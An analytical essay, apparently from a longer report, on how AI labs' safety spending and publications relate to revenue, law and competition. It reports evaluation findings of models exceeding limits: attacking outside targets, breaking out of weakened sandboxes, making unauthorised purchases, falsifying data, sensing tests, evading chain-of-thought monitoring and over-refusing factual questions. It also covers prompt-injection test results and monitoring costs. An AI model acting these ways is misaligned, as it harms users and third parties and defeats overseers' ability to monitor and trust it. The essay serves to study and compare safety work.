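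Most of the 1.2 billion users still pay nothing. Ads were earning about $1 billion a year in August, and OpenAI lost more than ten times that amount from July to September. So the investors' case for the consumer business depends on advertising growing many times over or on far more people subscribing. If either happens, OpenAI could become mainly a consumer company again, with a stronger financial interest in how often people return to ChatGPT than it had when the flattering update won its A/B test.

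## What safety work each lab pays for

Few public figures exist for what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend on safety, so it is hard to compare their budgets and see whether their customers affect them. OpenAI came closest to giving a figure in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team called Superalignment, which was meant to find ways for people to control AI smarter than themselves. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the work told Fortune that it had never received that much. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

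Outsiders have to judge a lab's safety work from what it publishes, mainly system cards, research papers and safety policies. These show what the lab tested and was willing to disclose, but not what the work cost.

### What the system cards cover

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published two days earlier, describes one model in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic published another card with version 5.2 in November, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* refers readers to that card for the testing methods. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared in October. The table adds some older results, with their dates.

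| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' wellbeing | Long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and six tests for under-18s | Conversations about suicide and self-harm (2025) | Separate company policies on child safety, sexual content and medical information |
| Sycophancy | A score published with GPT-5 (2025) | Part of automated audits of Claude (2025) | A chapter on harmful manipulation, a related risk |
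| Prompt injection | Its own tests and an outside company's | An outside company's test of Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | A research paper on defending Gemini (2025) |
| Biology and cyberattack | Attempts to get round refusals, and a "Critical" rating for cyber ability | Fable blocks some tasks, while approved organisations can use Mythos | Tests of ability, safeguards and outside testing for both |
| Deception and other misaligned behaviour | Simulated offices, decoy targets, false reports about finished work | Automated audits and attempts to leave a restricted environment | Cheating, overreach and loss of control |
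| Outside testing | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan | UK AI Security Institute, among others | Independent testers for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation |

A short entry may only mean that the lab reports the work elsewhere. Google's report follows its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers severe risks from highly capable models, so the report is unlikely to include research on lonely users. Google (2026) describes its rules on child safety and medical information in a separate report on responsible AI.

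OpenAI's attention to wellbeing is consistent with the customers it serves and the lawsuits it faces. In its newer tests, a simulated user reacts to each answer and keeps pushing, and OpenAI scores every reply instead of only the last one. This helps test for the weakness ChatGPT had shown in long conversations. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects, but OpenAI built the tests from cases its earlier models had handled badly, so the scores are weak evidence of how Astra behaves in ordinary conversations.

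An outside test of resistance to prompt injection found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's own test did. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them. In that test, resistance to instructions hidden in other people's material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell to about an eighteenth of their earlier rate. Gray Swan, a security testing company, tried 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, about a third of the 27.0% rate for Sol. A model trained against one attacker may resist that attacker better than it resists others.

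The labs' tests for misaligned behaviour changed most after things went wrong. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, earlier OpenAI models had gone beyond their task while working on very hard hacking exercises. OpenAI then placed a decoy beside similar exercises to test whether a model would attack it instead of solving the assigned problem. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort, and Astra never did.

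Anthropic's results show a similar jump. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But in June Anthropic had reported that its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, about the same as in Claude Opus 4.8. That good result evidently didn't rule out a serious fault that other tests could find.

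Customers have a direct interest in this work. In OpenAI's simulated offices, where instructions were ambiguous and permissions complicated, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. Giving the models rules on when to ask for approval cut Sol's rate to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. An agent that exceeds its instructions can cost a company money long before any agent can cause a catastrophe, so a lab can now justify some of its research on misaligned AI as product improvement.

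Google's report has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, compared with 12 on weapons of mass destruction and 7 on cyberattack. Chapter length is a poor measure of effort, but a company that depends on advertising might have preferred to avoid the subject. OpenAI, which had no advertising at the time, stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025.

### When outsiders run the tests

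The UK government's AI Security Institute found behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's decoy test had not found. The institute simulated hard hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra couldn't reach any real systems, and it often considered that it might be in a simulation, so the institute is unsure how it would behave outside one.

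Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs whose prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. However, in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 also considered that it might be in an alignment test.

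OpenAI also published unwelcome findings about Astra in its system card. The model had become better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and less likely to reveal misbehaviour there. It sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when told to. OpenAI would probably have left these findings out if it had written the card only to attract customers.

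In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models, which made their different tests easier to compare. Each lab used the other's API with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at least as well aligned overall as its own. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help simulated users do harm, including with drugs and biological weapons. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to the extreme form, going along with a user's delusions.

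Anthropic sold Opus 4 mainly for professional work, and OpenAI had introduced GPT-4.1 for developers using its API. Having business customers evidently hadn't prevented sycophancy in either model. OpenAI found that Claude was good at prioritizing instructions correctly but easier than o3 to trick into breaking its rules. Claude also declined up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes.

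The exercise produced no overall winner because each lab designed its tests around its own models and neither tested GPT-5, which came out that month. But it showed that competitors could check each other's safety work. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over alleged breaches of its terms, but said it would still allow safety testing.

### Which research the labs publish

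Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined papers by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 about safety and reliability. They then searched all the titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses, such as "misinformation" and "addictive". They counted a paper as half an OpenAI paper if half of its authors worked there.

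Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with the high-risk subjects. The universities published more papers overall, so the table gives some of the counts per thousand papers.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Behaviour, including sycophancy and persuasion | 3.9 | 4.5 |

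Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did and about misinformation a third as often. That fits the revenue explanation, since invented facts annoy paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. The bottom row fits less well. Universities had no chat app to protect, yet they wrote about sycophancy and persuasion almost as rarely as companies did, and the study found no paper from either group on chatbot addiction or relationships with chatbots.

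A keyword search misses papers that use different terms. The sample also ended in March 2025, the month OpenAI and MIT published their studies of emotional use, and before the flattering update drew wide attention to sycophancy. The counts exclude system cards, where much of the later testing appears. They are good evidence of what labs neglected while their chatbots were becoming popular, but not of what labs do now.

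Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, the belief that the greatest danger is a future AI causing human extinction. They argue that this belief led researchers to study the model itself and pay less attention to the products people were already using. A belief about safety can therefore also leave gaps in safety research, and Anthropic's founders held this one strongly.

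The study also notes that companies have the best records of how people use AI but the least reason to publish them, because those records could reveal manipulation or privacy leaks. Lawsuits give companies even less reason to publish, because any internal study of harm may be used as evidence in court. The gap at Anthropic is different because Clio, its tool for studying conversations without reading them individually, covered users of the Claude app but not the businesses on its API, which supply most of its revenue.

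By the study's count, Google DeepMind produced 969 papers on generative AI, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. These totals include papers that aren't about safety, and Google's much larger research staff explains most of the gap.

### Anthropic's lead in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies' safety practices in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies. Each company's overall score is the average of its grades, with 4.0 equal to an A.

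| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D− |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.33 |

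Much of Anthropic's lead comes from its grades for governance and information sharing. Without those two categories, the grades average about 2.3 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI and 1.8 for Google, and Anthropic's lead over Google shrinks from 0.65 points to about 0.4. All three labs got the same grade for risk assessment, and two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks.

The experts relied on public documents and a questionnaire, so a company that did good work without disclosing it would score badly. The index also reflects the institute's own views. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

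No lab scored above a D+ on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Reviewers also objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that outsiders don't know which body at Google could stop a release without the executives' consent.

The index found that almost no company lets independent experts check its safety tests, and that OpenAI and Google offered to pay their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only after employees had been using it widely for some time. By September, OpenAI had changed its procedure to require an alignment test and a period of restricted use before Astra became widely available to staff. The Hugging Face incident is more likely than the index to have caused this change, since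 OpenAI's card attributes the stricter controls to the incident.

### Why customers won't pay for everyone's safety

Much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who aren't customers. Suppose a safety programme costs $500 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. On average it saves the world $1 billion a year, twice its cost. A bank that would bear a thousandth of the damage gains only $1 million a year, so it won't pay much extra for a safer model. The lab can't lose more than it is worth, so if it is worth $200 billion, the programme saves it at most $200 million a year, less than half the programme's cost.

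Competition weakens a lab's incentive to spend on safety, because being careful doesn't protect it from a disaster that a careless competitor causes. Liability law strengthens that incentive only up to the damages that would bankrupt the lab.

Anthropic's supporters can reply that a reputation for safety attracts customers. Banks want a supplier they can trust, and many people downloaded Claude after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. A reputation for safety also helps a lab hire researchers such as Leike. These benefits give a lab a reason to invest in safety, but mainly in the kind outsiders can see. A bank can check audit logs and encryption keys, but it cannot know whether a future model would sabotage its maker. One of the index's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than others when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

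Some of the work also benefits the labs' competitors. The UK institute tested OpenAI's Astra with a version of Petri, a tool for automated safety tests that Anthropic had released for free in 2025. Anthropic gained goodwill from the release but was not paid for the tool's use on Astra.

The monitoring of Astra is harder to classify because it benefits customers when it stops an agent from deleting their files, and everyone else when it stops an attack on a third party. OpenAI now monitors every external use in which the model operates tools, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power. The cost depends on how often the monitor runs. In the earlier example of a 50-step coding job that cost $14.30, a monitor at the same prices could read the finished record of 120,000 tokens for 48 cents, adding about 3%. If it reread the whole record after every step, so that it could stop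 the agent in time, it would cost nearly as much as the job. OpenAI hasn't published the total cost of the monitoring or how much of it serves each purpose.

### Comparisons that separate the causes

The order of events suggests that safety research began out of conviction. Anthropic published a method for training models on written principles in December 2022, three months before it released Claude. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, showed how to train AI on people's comparisons of its behaviour. OpenAI was then a non-profit with nothing to sell. The method later became essential to ChatGPT and so helped create OpenAI's business.

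Companies with similar customers can score very differently on safety. Mistral, a French lab, sells largely to businesses and governments, as Anthropic does, but it came last in the index while Anthropic came first. Google and Meta both rely on advertising, yet Google scored 2.01 and Meta 1.32. These gaps suggest that the source of revenue doesn't determine a lab's safety work. Anthropic is far richer than Mistral, which may account for some of the gap between them, but publishing a safety policy or a whistleblowing procedure doesn't take billions of dollars.

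Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have different customers, but the Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI's policy, for example, lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a risky model without similar safeguards. Competition explains this better than revenue does, since each lab fears that its rivals will continue if it pauses.

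Google's safety work has grown while its main business has stayed the same. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described its approach to misaligned AI as "exploratory". Eleven months later, the Argon report had a long section on loss of control, including an assessment of the model's alignment. More capable models and legal duties that began between the two reports are both likely causes.

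The law's clearest effect is on what labs publish on time. Critics told Fortune (2025) that Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also broke a promise made at the White House in July 2023. Nobody could fine Google for that, but a similar delay could now break California's law. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists cards even for small and specialised models, although the law focuses on the largest ones. According to the index, legal deadlines also led companies to publish fuller safety policies, but many of these still lack measurable limits and independent audits.

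The lawsuits can explain OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance, but California's law can't, because it concerns catastrophic risks. The amount of detail on biological weapons is also hard to attribute to the law, because the detail came first. In mid-2025, Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted more than ten biological and chemical tests for Claude Opus 4. It rated the description of those tests highly detailed and Gemini 2.5 Pro's moderately detailed. Customer demand doesn't explain Anthropic's work either, since no customer was asking for a trial of whether its model helped people acquire bioweapons.

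Of the possible reasons for a lab's safety work, recruitment is the hardest for outsiders to tell apart from conviction. A lab that hires people who care about safety will do more safety work whether its leaders believe in it or only want to attract those people. Safety work that most employees never heard about would suggest conviction, but the public would probably not hear about it either.

Revenue helps explain why AI companies study accuracy more than misinformation, why companies that sell agents measure prompt injection so carefully, and why OpenAI has so many tests for distressed users. It explains little of the early research on misaligned AI or the work on biological weapons.

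### The dispute over Anthropic's record

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough by its own standards. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, it dropped the promise to do this alone, and whether it would consider a pause now depended partly on what its competitors were doing. One of the index's reviewers judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

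Anthropic argues in its defence that if one careful company paused, the world could become less safe, because less careful companies would take the lead and set the standards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The new policy also added duties, including regular risk reports and outside reviews of some of those reports, and kept an officer responsible for ensuring the company follows its rules.

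The argument is reasonable, but almost any lab could use it as an excuse, since each can say that the others are less careful. Anthropic also knew about competitors when it made the original promise. By 2026, it had far more revenue to lose by keeping that promise, and its rivals were much stronger. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported the option of a pause. Future of Life Institute points out that each version would require several companies in several countries to stop together under terms they could verify, and that nobody has defined what would start or end it.

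On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. By 24 November the centre had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

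Such a mixed group probably had several reasons for signing. People who want faster development may dislike Anthropic's support for regulation, while safety researchers think it has done too little. The statement doesn't show that other labs are safer. Max Tegmark signed it, though the Future of Life Institute, where he is president, had ranked Anthropic first in its index four months earlier. Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic came first with a C+. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 acknowledges that the centre helped with a virology test Anthropic used in June.

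Mowshowitz objects to how Anthropic describes itself to investors. The prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, apparently to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, Anthropic may be more committed to safety than the prospectus suggests, but shareholders who bought because of that description will have grounds to object when the company makes those sacrifices. Anthropic plans to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company, without waiting for the rest of the industry.

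The index's reviewers also criticised Anthropic's military work, citing a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike reportedly killed about 120 children. Asked about the company's possible role, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over its limits on autonomous weapons, but those limits would not have prevented such a strike.

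Anthropic refused the Pentagon and dropped its promise to pause development alone in the same month. It accepted a large, immediate loss to keep two limits on how others use Claude, but loosened a limit on its own development that might have made it lose its place among the leading labs. Critics and supporters tend to cite only one of these decisions. Conviction explains the refusal well, but it evidently influenced Anthropic less when the company feared falling behind.

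Anthropic's unusual legal structure doesn't settle whether safety or profit will prevail next time. Mowshowitz thinks the trust that can elect most of its board looks like a good governance body, but not one designed for AI safety. The founders can also overrule the trust with the employees' support. A decision to hold back a profitable model while competitors release theirs would therefore depend mostly on the founders, who would also have to explain the lost sales to new shareholders.
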